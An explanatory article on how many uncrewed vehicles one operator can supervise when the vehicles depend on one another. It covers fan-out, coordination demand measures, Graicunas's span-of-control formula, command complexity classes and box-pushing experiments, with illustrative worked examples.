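# How many uncrewed vehicles one operator can supervise when the vehicles must cooperate

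## Why the count changes when vehicles depend on one another

Fan-out, the usual estimate of how many vehicles one operator can supervise, assumes that the operator attends to one vehicle for a short interaction time (IT), then attends to the others in turn while the first carries on acceptably by itself for a longer neglect time (NT). The operator can then supervise 1 + NT/IT vehicles. Both times describe a single vehicle, and the estimate treats the operator's total work as a sum of identical visits. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, describes the result as an upper bound even for robots that operate independently. When vehicles are dependent, meaning that their progress or correct action depends on what other vehicles do, the visits and neglect times are no longer separate, and the estimate can be much further off.

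### How dependence adds to the operator's work

A standard example, described by Sycara and Lewis in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, is an operator steering two robots that push a box together. After one robot pushes a corner of the box, the operator must direct the other robot to push the other corner and straighten the path, and then the first robot needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis call the result "cascading demands". Attending to one robot therefore also creates work on its partner. An estimate that leaves out this extra work understates the time each vehicle needs, and so overstates how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

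The box also changes the neglect time. Suppose that a robot on an open floor can go 50 seconds after an instruction before it drifts unacceptably. At the box, the same instruction is out of date as soon as the operator moves the partner, because that movement changes what the robot should do, and this may be only 10 seconds later. If IT is 10 seconds, the fan-out formula gives six robots on the open floor but only two at the box, and those two fully occupy the operator.

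The calculation becomes circular when vehicles depend on one another. A dependent vehicle's neglect time varies with the number of its partners and how often the operator redirects them, which the formula is supposed to determine. Trials of a single vehicle cannot measure this neglect time. Better navigation on each vehicle may not help much either, because it lengthens the time a vehicle can manage alone but does not reduce interruptions from its partners.

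Faults also spread from one robot to others. Most earlier researchers assumed that a robot in difficulty sends a request for help, which joins a queue that the operator clears one request at a time. Kaminka and Elmaliach point out in *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams* that this works when each robot's task is separate. In tight cooperation, where robots must synchronise continuously, one stuck robot soon produces several requests because its partners cannot proceed either. These requests all have the same cause, but the operator may well start with one from a robot that is only waiting for the stuck one. Meanwhile, the healthy robots stand idle because their next action depends on how the operator resolves the fault.

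Cooperation also gives the operator more to watch. Kaminka and Elmaliach describe three robots moving in a triangle, where the operator drives the leader and the other two follow automatically. The operator has to steer towards the destination while monitoring the triangle, and slow the leader or speed it up as necessary. No single robot's camera shows the triangle, so the operator has to infer it from several views. In Kaminka and Elmaliach's experiments, a display of the robots' relative positions reduced formation failures. Six vehicles form 15 pairs, though an operator seldom needs to watch every pair. If five of the vehicles position themselves relative to a leader, the operator has only five relations to check, in addition to the condition of each vehicle.

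Vehicles that share no task can still depend on one another if they share a space. Grabowski and Christiansen (2005), in *A Simplified Taxonomy of Command and Control Structures for Robot Teams*, discuss the Minnesota Scouts, camera robots the size of a soda can that relay video to a soldier. The operator would need to do some coordination if several Scouts were in one area, and they consider it more manageable to send the Scouts to different areas. They also describe exploring robots that block one another's routes to open ground until the whole team may be gridlocked. A span of control, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise with acceptable performance, may therefore hold for widely spaced vehicles but not for the same vehicles in a corridor.

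### A worked example

The figures that follow are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let IT be 10 seconds and NT 50 seconds. The operator must then return to each vehicle within 60 seconds of starting the previous visit, and six independent vehicles fill the minute exactly. Now add 2 seconds of extra work on each partner at every visit. If every vehicle has p partners, the number of vehicles n must satisfy

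n × (10 + 2p) ≤ 60.

If each vehicle has one partner, a visit takes 12 seconds and five visits fit into the minute, so the limit falls from six vehicles to five. In practice, that means two pairs and a fifth vehicle that works alone, because a third pair would bring the total to 72 seconds. If every vehicle depends on every other, each has p = n − 1 partners and the condition becomes n(10 + 2(n − 1)) ≤ 60. Three vehicles need 42 seconds and four need 64, so the limit is three. This is half the limit for independent vehicles, although each partner adds only a fifth to the length of an ordinary visit.

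| Vehicles | Independent | In pairs (an odd vehicle works alone) | Two neighbours each | All depend on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 s | 24 s | – | 24 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 34 s | 42 s | 42 s |
| 4 | 40 s | 48 s | 56 s | 64 s |
| 5 | 50 s | 58 s | 70 s | 90 s |
| 6 | 60 s | 72 s | 84 s | 120 s |
| Most that fit into 60 s | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

When vehicles depend on one another, the operator's work can still grow in proportion to the size of the team. In a ring where each vehicle has two neighbours, each vehicle takes 14 seconds of the operator's time, however large the ring becomes. The operator can manage fewer vehicles than if they were independent, but each added vehicle brings the same amount of work. The work grows faster than the team when each new vehicle becomes a partner of all those already present. In the right-hand column, going from one vehicle to two adds 14 seconds of work,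 and going from five to six adds 30.

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to judge investments in autonomy. Suppose they lengthen the neglect time from 50 seconds to 590, giving the operator ten minutes for a full round. The limit for independent vehicles rises tenfold, from six to 60. If every vehicle depends on every other, the limit rises from three to 15. As such a team grows, it would gain more from cutting the 2 seconds of work per partner, which requires changing how the vehicles coordinate.

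The example makes two simplifications, one that understates the operator's work and one that overstates it. First, it counts only the first round of corrections after each visit, although correcting one vehicle may require further corrections to its partners. If each second of work on a vehicle creates a fifth of a second of work on every partner, a visit to a vehicle in a pair takes 10 + 2 + 0.4 + … = 12.5 seconds in total, close to the 12 seconds the example counts. Among six mutually dependent vehicles, however, each second of work creates another full second across the five partners, so the corrections never end. Second, the example treats every correction as separate from the next visit to the partner. A correction that also does part of the work of that visit adds less time than the table indicates, and in box pushing this overlap may be considerable.

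### When one stoppage halts the team

Apart from its effect on the operator's attention, dependence between vehicles increases the output lost when one gets stuck. Suppose each of six vehicles is stuck 10% of the time, independently of the others. If they work separately, the team's average output is that of 5.4 vehicles. If any stoppage halts everyone, the team works only when all six are free, which is 0.9^6, or 53%, of the time, and its output falls to that of about 3.2 vehicles. If they work in three separate pairs, each pair works 81% of the time, and the team's output is that of about 4.9 vehicles.

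An organisation that required the team to be moving at least 70% of the time could field three fully interlocked vehicles (73%) but not four (66%), even if the operator had time to spare. On the same assumptions, total output peaks at about 3.5 vehicles' worth with a team of nine or ten, then falls as more vehicles are added.

In a real team, the share of time each vehicle is stuck would not stay at 10%. Stuck vehicles spend part of that time waiting for the operator, who takes longer to reach each one when there are more of them. Stoppages may also share a cause, such as a lost radio link. They would then coincide more often, and the team would work for more than 53% of the time. A halted team may also need fewer routine visits, easing the operator's load. A fan-out calculation includes none of these effects, and experiments would be needed to find out how far they cancel out.

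### An earlier count of relationships

Management theorists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s, when they argued over how many subordinates one manager could direct. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, published an answer in March 1933. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it, and *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) recounts its history.

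Graicunas counted six relationships that a supervisor, Tom, must manage with two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each man alone and with each in the other's presence, and must also keep in mind what each thinks of the other. For n subordinates, Graicunas counted n single relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, and n(2^n/2 − 1) relationships with groups. The total, n(2^n/2 + n − 1), is 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. Counting each pair and each group only once still gives 78 for six. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

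The weakness is that these are only possible relationships, and a manager doesn't need to attend to most of them. Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, gives the example of a life insurance company whose actuary may deal daily with the controller and much less often with the agency director, though all three report to the same executive. Nelson focuses instead on how often a relationship requires attention and how much attention it then takes. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, makes the same objection and cites a 1951 survey of 141 companies in which the median president had between eight and nine direct subordinates. The survey did not establish that those presidents supervised well, but it casts doubt on a ceiling of five.

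The ceiling also largely restates an assumption. Graicunas supposed that one supervisor could watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates.

Graicunas thought a larger span was possible where one subordinate's work does not affect that of the others, because the cross and group relationships then matter much less. His example was a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates, three of them commanding uniform brigades with no regular cross relationships. Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the 1937 volume, later included this condition in a rule, quoted by Rogers, that limits a superior to five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks".

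For vehicles, the first two terms of the formula are the useful ones. The work in the all-on-all column of the table is 10n + 2n(n − 1), which counts Graicunas's single relationships at 10 seconds each and his cross relationships at 2 seconds each. Graicunas saw no way to give different kinds of relationship comparable weights, so he counted them all alike. For an operator, each relationship can be weighted by the seconds of attention it needs. This also answers Nelson's objection, because a relationship that needs no attention adds no work. The group term is harder to justify. It supplies 186 of the 222 relationships for six subordinates and reflects the way people behave differently when others are present. An operator of six vehicles has no reason to deal with every possible subset of them. Without the group term, the count is n², or 36 for six vehicles, so the argument supports growth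 faster than the size of the team but gives little reason to expect the much steeper growth in Graicunas's table.

### Three classes of command complexity

Sycara and Lewis describe the difference between these cases with a notation that computer scientists use to express how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Command complexity is how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n.

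In proportional control, O(n), the operator repeats much the same actions for each independent vehicle, so twice as many vehicles mean twice the work. Fan-out applies to this kind of control. An organisation can add vehicles by adding operators, since no operator needs to know what the others' vehicles are doing. In constant control, O(1), one action directs any number of vehicles, as when the operator draws a search area on a map and the vehicles divide it among themselves. The operator's effort grows faster than the number of vehicles, O(>n), when the operator has to manage the dependencies between them personally. Sycara and Lewis put box pushing in this category and warn that, depending on the task, such control could demand arbitrarily large effort. The runaway corrections among six interlocked vehicles in the worked example are one way this could happen.

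All three classes can occur with the same aircraft and the same screen. Sycara and Lewis illustrate them with FalconView, mapping software from which an operator directs several uncrewed aircraft. Marking out a search area is O(1), setting waypoints for each aircraft is O(n), and coordinating the waypoints so that the aircraft attack in sync is O(>n). The class therefore depends on what the operator has to do, not on the vehicles or even the mission alone.

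How fast the operator's work grows with the number of vehicles depends on who manages their coordination, not just on how closely they cooperate. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) reserves the class O(>n), in which work grows faster than the number of robots, for tasks where robots must coordinate carefully and the human is responsible for managing that coordination. Its example of O(1), in which work stays constant, is a fixed formation where the human drives one robot and the rest follow. These robots cooperate closely, yet adding followers does not add commands. If the operator had to hold the same formation by steering each robot, the work would be O(>n).

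The notation describes how the operator's work grows as vehicles are added, but not how much work a team of a given size requires. If drawing and checking a search area took 40 seconds and directing one vehicle took 10, directing vehicles individually would be quicker for three vehicles and slower for five. For the small teams in most laboratory work, the time needed to set up a group command may matter as much as how the work grows with team size.

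### When the vehicles do the coordinating

Once the vehicles coordinate themselves, the conclusion reverses, and a count based on individual control can be far too low. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain that when one command goes to several robots, the operator spends less interaction time on each, so fan-out rises. With the earlier figures, an operator who can serve six independent vehicles could serve six independent groups. If each group had five vehicles that worked out their own parts, the total would be 30. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work that put the limit for one operator at eight to twelve robots, and they report a 2021 field experiment in which one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles, with other staff in support.

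Dependence reduces the operator's work here, because a group of vehicles that share a plan can follow a single instruction, whereas six vehicles on unrelated tasks need six. The saving lasts only while the groups stay independent of one another. If two groups have to arrive together and the software doesn't arrange it, the operator must coordinate the groups instead of individual vehicles.

An operator can give only a narrow range of orders in this way. Sycara and Lewis note that designers fix the goals and behaviour of a self-coordinating swarm in advance, so it is hard to give the swarm more than very limited instructions, such as to move to a new area. Software that assigns roles to individual robots allows more purposeful plans, but it needs so much communication that it is too slow for large teams. Goodrich and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the literature they review. Researchers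 had used simple instructions, such as grouping and searching, with simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots, and more complicated ones, such as a coordinated rendezvous, with smaller teams.

The operator's work can grow with the number of vehicles even when the number of commands does not. In Kaminka and Elmaliach's triangle, the followers kept station automatically, so the number of commands was O(1), but the operator still had to watch the formation and restore it when it broke. Some duties must also be done for each vehicle. Sycara and Lewis classify approving targets and identifying victims as O(n) tasks, and Sycara's slides add that exploiting the information collected took 77% of the human effort in operations with the Predator drone. Suppose that group commands take 20 seconds of every minute and each vehicle needs an average of 1 second of individual attention. The operator could then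 supervise 40 vehicles. Halving the individual attention would double that number, while speeding up group commands would add at most 20 vehicles.

For some swarms, neglect time (how long they can safely go without attention) does not tell the operator when to intervene, because waiting can improve performance. Fan-out assumes that performance declines until the operator returns, but Sycara describes simulated swarms that did better when the human waited, an effect named "neglect benevolence". In one case, an instruction given as soon as the goal changed split the swarm, and only four robots reached the new goal. When the instruction was delayed, all the robots reached it. Sycara and colleagues later proved that the effect occurs in every stable linear time-invariant system, a broad class of mathematical models of motion and control.

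### Testing the growth curve

Sycara and Lewis draw the three classes as curves of operator resources against number of vehicles and label the relationship "hypothesized". Sycara's slides show the same curves against a "cognitive limit", without values for either axis. The order of the curves follows from the argument, but how steeply the O(>n) curve rises and at what team size it crosses the limit are open questions. Sycara and Lewis rely on earlier experiments for the view that O(>n) control is extremely difficult even with few robots, which would be evidence that the demand on the operator is high but not of how it grows with the number of robots.

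Experiments with two robots cannot show how the pattern of dependence affects the count. In the worked example, two vehicles need 24 seconds whether each depends on one partner or all depend on all, and the two rules give different times only with three or more vehicles. A proper test would keep the task and interface the same and vary the number of vehicles in several steps, say from two to eight. It would compare independent vehicles, dependent vehicles that the operator coordinates, and dependent vehicles that coordinate themselves. It would also vary the number of partners separately from team size, because eight vehicles linked in a ring should give a different curve from eight that all depend on one another.

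Experimenters would have to record both the operator's time and performance. Time spent cannot exceed 100%, so its curve flattens once the operator is overwhelmed, and any extra demand then appears as worse performance. They should not expect a sudden collapse at that limit, since Sycara and Lewis cite human data in which performance per robot declines smoothly as teams grow.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the necessary range of sizes. Across its two studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, reported the colour of one that had vanished, and rated their workload. Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. Workload depended partly on the previous swarm size. It tended to stay high after a small reduction, and after a small increase it was often no higher,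 or even lower, than when the size had not changed. After larger changes, these differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell if the swarm had grown. A test of the growth curve would therefore have to balance the order in which operators see different team sizes, as these studies did with their size changes.

The participants only monitored the drones and gave no commands. The drones flocked by themselves, and no action on one drone created work on another. The results therefore apply to the effort of watching a group that coordinates itself, whereas the O(>n) curve applies to operators who have to do the coordinating. Hunt and colleagues expect that in practice software could do most of the monitoring, leaving operators more time to assign tasks and handle new problems.

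## How coordination demand is measured

To measure the work that dependence between vehicles adds for an operator, researchers have to separate it from the work each vehicle would need anyway. The model behind fan-out has no term for this added work. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect time to work out how far an operator's free time could go towards running several robots. Their model does not account for what the operator does during a robot's neglect time. Wang and Lewis, in *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams*, extended the model to dependent robots by dividing up that time.

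### Occupied time and free time

Suppose an operator is pushing a box with robots A and B. While A runs unattended, the operator is either controlling B to keep it in step with A, or controlling nothing. The time spent on B is A's occupied time (OT), and the rest is free time (FT), so

NT = FT + OT.

Coordination demand (CD) is the share of a robot's neglect time that goes on its partners. Team attention demand (TAD) is the share of all time that the operator spends controlling or coordinating the team:

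CD = ΣOT / ΣNT = 1 − ΣFT / ΣNT

TAD = Σ(IT + OT) / Σ(IT + NT)

The sums cover every episode in a session. An episode is one visit to the robot plus the neglect time that follows. Coordination demand (CD) is 0 when the operator spends none of the neglect time on the robot's partners and 1 when the operator has no free time left.

In an example 60-second log, the operator spends 10 seconds on A, is free for 15, spends 10 on B and is free for another 25. A's neglect time is 50 seconds, of which B takes 10, so A's CD is 0.2. The operator is busy for 20 of the 60 seconds, so TAD is 0.33. If B needs 30 seconds instead of 10 and the log is still 60 seconds long, A's CD rises to 0.6 and TAD to 0.67. The table also gives the figures for B, assuming the same minute repeats.

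| Log | Robot | IT | OT | FT | NT | CD | TAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s on B | A | 10 s | 10 s | 40 s | 50 s | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 s on B | B | 10 s | 10 s | 40 s | 50 s | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 30 s on B | A | 10 s | 30 s | 20 s | 50 s | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 30 s on B | B | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Time the operator spends on B is interaction time for B and occupied time for A, so adding the two robots' CDs makes no sense. In the second log, the CDs differ because the operator's long visits to B take up much of A's neglect time, while the short visits to A take up less of B's. TAD describes the whole team and is the same whichever robot it is calculated for.

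An operator can have little time to spare even when CD is low. If the operator spent 40 seconds of the minute on A and 4 on B, A's CD would again be 0.2, but TAD would be 0.73. Most of the work would then be ordinary control of A, so software that synchronised the two robots would save little of it. Such software might save a good deal in the log with 30 seconds on B.

### From a log to a measurement

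Software can record the time of every command, but free time is harder to measure because an operator who is watching the robots also issues no commands. In a box-pushing experiment that used the measure, participants had a simple matching task to do whenever they were not occupied with a robot. Their work on this task indicated free time better than the gaps between commands did. Without such a check, monitoring counts as free time, and CD would come out too low for a task like watching over Kaminka and Elmaliach's triangle of robots.

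The formula also counts every second spent on another robot as coordination. If A and B were searching separate buildings, the operator's log could be identical to the first one above. None of the 10 seconds on B would be occupied time for A, so CD should be 0, but the formula would still give 0.2. Experimenters therefore have to know from the task whether the robots depend on each other. The assumption is reasonable for box pushing, since nearly every command to one robot responds to something the other has done, and Wang and Lewis found that measured demand in that task agreed with the model's predictions.

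Another difficulty is that neglect time has two meanings. In the model it is how long a robot can go without attention, but in a log it is how long the robot actually went without attention, which may be longer. Suppose A needs a visit after 50 seconds but the operator, busy or distracted, returns only after 110, having spent 10 seconds on B. A's measured CD falls from 0.2 to 0.09, although the coordination work has not changed and A has done poorly for a minute. Sycara and Lewis point out that operators may well give a robot more time in slack periods and leave it longer than usual when busy. Experimenters who record each robot's performance as well as the commands can tell whether a gap in attention harmed that performance.

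### The version for mixed teams

In box pushing, each robot has a fixed partner, but in a mixed team the operator can often choose which robots work together. If three robots carry laser scanners for mapping and three carry cameras for finding victims, any camera robot can work with any mapping robot, and the pairs may change during the mission. Because no robot then has a fixed partner from which to calculate its occupied time, the mixed-team version of CD uses averages for each type of vehicle.

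For a given type of robot, average occupied time is the total time the operator spends on all other types, divided by the number of visits to this type. If the operator visits the mapping robots nine times and spends 180 seconds altogether on the camera robots, the mapping robots' average occupied time is 20 seconds per visit.

Neglect time takes more care. A robot that the operator uses once and then abandons has no second visit to mark the end of its neglect time, and counting the rest of the session would distort the average. The formula starts from the average episode for the type and multiplies it by the number of robots effectively in rotation. If a type has m robots, and the operator visits them l₁, l₂, …, lₘ times, the weight for uneven use is

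w = Σl / (m × max l),

and w × m is the equivalent number of evenly used robots. Three robots that the operator serves 6, 3 and 0 times have a weight of 9 / (3 × 6) = 0.5, so they count as 1.5 evenly used robots. With three visits each they would count as three, and if one robot received all nine visits they would count as one.

Suppose the average episode for the type lasts 40 seconds. If the operator uses three robots evenly, each waits its turn and the estimated round is 120 seconds. If the operator visits them 6, 3 and 0 times, the estimate is 60 seconds. The weighting is equivalent to dividing the total time of the nine episodes, 360 seconds, by the six visits to the busiest robot, so the ignored robot no longer distorts the estimate.

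The drawback is that CD now depends on how the operator spreads visits within a type. Each visit takes 20 seconds of occupied time in both cases, but when the round is half as long, those 20 seconds make up at least twice the share of it. An operator who concentrates on one mapping robot will therefore raise the CD of mapping robots without coordinating any more than before.

A more serious problem is that the mixed-team version counts all time spent on other types of robot as occupied time, and therefore as coordination, so ordinary work can inflate the measure. An operator may spend 60 seconds on a camera robot, 10 moving it into an area that a mapping robot has mapped and 50 studying its picture for victims. The formula counts all 60 seconds as coordination with the mapping robots. If a clearer camera cut the 50 seconds to 20, measured coordination demand would fall even though the robots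 depended on one another as much as before. The formula also leaves out coordination between robots of the same type. When the operator steers two mapping robots away from the same corridor, the time counts as interaction with mapping robots and adds nothing to their occupied time.

Experimenters could correct both errors by labelling each intervention with its purpose, perhaps by replaying the session and asking the operator. Labelling would make the measure less convenient, since a program can otherwise calculate it from a log of any task.

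### Reading a high or low value

CD can be low even when a task is hard, because if the operator gives up on a robot's partners, there is no occupied time to record. The experimenters who tried the mixed-team version on a search with six robots gave this explanation for the low values in one typical session, where CD was 0.185 for one robot type and 0.06 for the other.

Larger teams make such neglect more likely. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien had pairs of operators share 24 simulated search robots. When the operators had to plot the routes themselves, they gave an average of 7.7 robots only one set of waypoints and an average of 4.3 robots none. The study did not calculate CD, and its robots depended only weakly on one another, but a log of such sessions would contain many robots with little or no interaction time from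 which to calculate it. Reports of CD need to include the number of robots the operator actually used.

Used with that caution, CD can help diagnose problems. In the six-robot search, the experimenters plotted each participant's CD and attention demand against performance, picked out three unusual cases and compared them with saved maps. In one case, a robot was caught on a desk. The other two involved robots that the participant had stopped using or never used.

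Measuring demand by time and by number of interventions can also give opposite results. In the same search, operators spent more time controlling robots when the mapping sensors had a long range, but visited the mapping robots more often when the range was short. Suppose one operator gives ten commands of 3 seconds each and another steers a robot twice, for 20 seconds each time. The second operator has the higher demand by time, at 40 seconds against 30, but the first breaks off from other work five times as often. The experimenters suggest that time suits long operations such as manual steering, while counts may suit brief commands better. Since CD uses only time, a study that replaces steering with waypoints could report a large fall in demand even though interruptions rise.

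Free time also has to come in stretches long enough to use. Forty free seconds in a row would let an operator deal with a separate vehicle, whereas forty separate one-second gaps would be of little use, yet both give the same CD. Irregular timing matters even when the average looks adequate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderate variation in neglect time could leave an operator waiting 90% of the time. Reporting the length of each free interval as well as the total would show whether a team has spare capacity.

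Neither CD nor TAD captures mental effort or strategy. An operator who thinks for 20 seconds about where two robots should meet, then enters a waypoint in 5, has spent 25 seconds on coordination, but a log of commands records only 5. The researchers who ran the six-robot search expected CD to be related to the number of victims found, but it was not. They attributed this to decisions such as which areas to search, which can be poor even when the operator keeps the robots synchronised. They concluded that time alone was not enough to judge a system, and proposed adding measures such as mental demand, situation awareness and task complexity.

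The main limitation of CD for estimating span of control is that it describes a team already in use. A TAD of 0.33 for one pair suggests that an operator could run three such pairs, six robots in all, if the pairs don't depend on one another. It doesn't show what happens when a third robot joins the same box, because the log contains no visits to a third robot and no corrections that it caused. CD by itself is even less useful, since the same value of 0.2 went with a TAD of 0.33 in one example above and 0.73 in another. The box-pushing study by Wang and Lewis, which Sycara and Lewis cite for the difficulty of O(>n) control, used teams of two robots throughout, so it measured coordination demand at only one team size.

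### Listing dependencies before the vehicles exist

Experimenters can log occupied time only once the operator has a system to use. Designers have to decide much earlier which coordination to leave to the operator and which to build into the vehicles, so they need a way to set out the dependencies on paper.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) present the interdependence analysis table in *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks a task into subtasks and lists what each requires, such as sensing an obstacle or judging whether a robot can drive through it. The columns show alternative teams for each requirement, in which one member does the work and others may support it. The designer then colours each cell.

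| Colour | For the performer | For a supporting member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the necessary ability, but not enough | Must help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues distinguish required support, without which the task fails, from opportunistic support, which only improves performance. Both kinds create practical requirements. In one of their examples, a robot avoids obstacles by itself but sometimes misjudges whether it can pass one. For a person to help, the robot has to stop and ask at the right moments, the person has to be able to see the obstacle, and the answer has to change what the robot does. They call these requirements predictability, observability and directability, respectively.

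The same table could show whether coordination falls to the operator or to the vehicles, which affects span of control. Suppose two aircraft must reach a point together, so each needs to know when the other will arrive. Without a link between them, the aircraft would be red in that row and the operator's support orange, because the operator would have to manage every change of speed. With a link and software that adjusts their speeds, the aircraft would turn green or yellow. The operator would still have to monitor the software, but would step in only when it made a mistake. Johnson and colleagues stress that solving one dependency may create another, as when a blind person gains a guide dog and then has to direct where the dog goes.

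A team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks. One task was to pick up a hose. According to the table, the robot could not check its own grasp. The team still tried to automate the grasp with a recorded sequence of actions, which gave the operator no chance to check it, and the grasp failed repeatedly. The team then let the operator pause the sequence and change, repeat or skip a step. The operator used 50 such sequences in five competition runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

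The team won the 26-team contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but many things other than the method could explain the win, including the quality of the walking software. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. The contest also involved only one robot, so it did not test how well the table works for several vehicles that depend on one another. The table can show that an operator must confirm a grasp or a rendezvous, but not how many seconds this takes or how often it happens. Johnson and colleagues say that they do not directly address how to control the overhead of working jointly.

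### A network of work and information

In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (revised November 2026), IJtsma and Hargis try to add the missing element of time. They object that tables and diagrams are static, whereas coordination demands rise and fall during a mission, and that interdependence analysis does not represent coordinating as work. They propose instead a network with two kinds of node. Functions are things that people or robots do, and resources are the information and physical things that functions use or change. Arrows run from a resource to the functions that need it, and from a function to the resources it changes.

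The nodes lie in four layers, two for the task and two for its coordination:

- **Taskwork resources** include the terrain map, the robot's position and the planned path.
- **Distributed work** consists of the functions that carry out the mission, such as driving and path planning, and who has authority over each.
- **Coordination grounding** holds what one party knows about another, for example the operator's awareness of what the robot is doing.
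- **Synchrony** covers the work of keeping that knowledge current and acting on it, such as monitoring the robot, predicting its next move and redirecting it.

The coordination layers show the monitoring and prediction that a log of commands would not record. Their contents depend on who does what in the distributed work layer. If a designer gives path planning to the robot, the operator no longer has to plan but may have to check the robot's plan.

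IJtsma and Hargis applied the framework to one operator and one ground robot crossing a debris field. The robot had authority over driving and choosing its next waypoint, and the operator had authority over the camera angle. Planning the path, locating obstacles and assessing the robot's position could be assigned to either. IJtsma and Hargis compared the ways of dividing these three functions by calculating modularity, which is high when each party's functions link mostly to one another rather than to the other party's. They expected high modularity to mean less coordination.

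If the roles had matched the network's natural clusters, modularity would have been 0.285. The best score among the available divisions was 0.082, whether the operator located obstacles and assessed position or took all three shared functions. The worst was −0.163, when the operator planned the path and the robot did the other two. The low score makes sense because whoever plans the path needs to know where the robot and the obstacles are. But modularity reflects which links exist, not how long each takes to manage, a weakness it shares with Graicunas's count of a manager's relationships. It can rank two designs, but it doesn't show whether the difference between them is 2 seconds a minute or 40.

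The second part of the study simulated how often the two parties had to exchange information. Each function could use information only up to a certain age. If the robot reached a waypoint with a path that was 25 seconds old and the limit was 20, the simulation required a new path first, which might in turn require a new observation of the obstacles. IJtsma and Hargis ran the simulation 135 times, once for each combination of 15 age limits for the path, from 0 to 70 seconds, and nine distances over which the pair could see and plan ahead, from 2.5 to 20 metres. They counted an exchange whenever one party used information that the other had last updated, and took entry into unsafe ground as a sign that updates had come too late.

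When the robot and operator could plan further ahead, the robot could safely follow an older path, so the pair needed fewer exchanges. When they could plan only a short distance ahead, following a path that old sent the robot into debris. Each planning distance required a minimum number of exchanges for safety, and exchanges beyond that minimum added work for little benefit. IJtsma and Hargis conclude that designers should extend the distance over which the robot and operator can plan, and give operators a display of how current the plan is, particularly for when smoke or darkness shortens their view.

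IJtsma and Hargis made the simulated operator and robot act instantly and without mistakes because, they argue, a strategy that is difficult even for perfect agents will certainly be difficult in practice. But a strategy that looks manageable in the simulation may be too much for a person who needs several seconds to read a map. They also state that the toolkit is "not intended for verification or validation", and leave a comparison of design decisions made with and without it to future work. The 135 runs show the consequences of the model's assumptions, and no human operator took part in them.

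The case has only one robot, so it also lacks coordination between vehicles. The network could include such coordination, since a partner's planned path is one more resource that goes out of date, and IJtsma and Hargis name larger teams as a next step. As a rough example, suppose each of six vehicles needs an update on its partners' plans every 35 seconds, and each update passes through the operator and takes 5 seconds. The operator would spend about 51 seconds of every minute on updates alone. If plans stayed good for 70 seconds, this would fall to about 26 seconds, and if the vehicles exchanged plans directly, most of it would disappear. The actual time per update would have to come from trials with people. Experimenters could then compare the forecast with the TAD they measured once the team was running.

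## Experiments on pushing and formation tasks

Pushing a load and moving in formation are standard laboratory tasks for studying tight cooperation, because one robot that falls out of sync can ruin the task within seconds. Experiments differ in how much of the synchronising the operator does. In some, the operator directs every robot, while in others the robots synchronise themselves and the operator either drives one robot or gives one order to the whole team.

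### Two robots and a box

In the box-pushing experiment that Wang and Lewis published in 2007, 14 people with no experience of controlling robots pushed a box down a simulated hallway in three eight-minute sessions, whose order varied from person to person. In one session they steered two identical four-wheeled robots directly (teleoperation). In another they could also set waypoints on a map for the same two robots. In the remaining session they had both kinds of control, but a less capable three-wheeled robot replaced one of the two. Whenever neither robot needed attention, participants worked on the matching task used to indicate free time.

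Under teleoperation, none of the 14 operators did any of the matching task. Coordination demand (CD) was therefore 1 for both robots, and a single pair took all of the operator's time. Wang and Lewis had predicted this, because the box would stop as soon as the operator left both robots alone. But the formula would probably give the same figure for two teleoperated robots in separate rooms, since each stops whenever the operator turns away. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the shared box from the effect of steering.

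With waypoints, participants had time to spare because they could set both robots moving at once and do something else while the box kept moving. Wang and Lewis give CD values for a few participants whose behaviour stood out. With the like pair, two of them had CDs of 0.23 and 0.17. If the operator's visits to the two robots are equally long, a CD of c corresponds to a team attention demand (TAD) of 2c/(1 + c), so these two people were busy for about 37% and 29% of the time. At those rates, the first could have handled two boxes and the second three, if the free time came in usable stretches. Under teleoperation, each could handle only one.

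The unlike pair had a higher TAD than the like pair (p = 0.045). The four-wheeled robot's own CD was also higher when its partner was the three-wheeled model (p = 0.034). Wang and Lewis had expected this, because unequal pushes turn the box and the operator has to correct it more often. The records of the box's speed support this explanation, showing frequent bumping and the poorest cooperation in this condition. However, the unlike pair also contained a worse robot, and some of the extra attention may have gone to driving it. A session with two three-wheeled robots would have separated the two effects.

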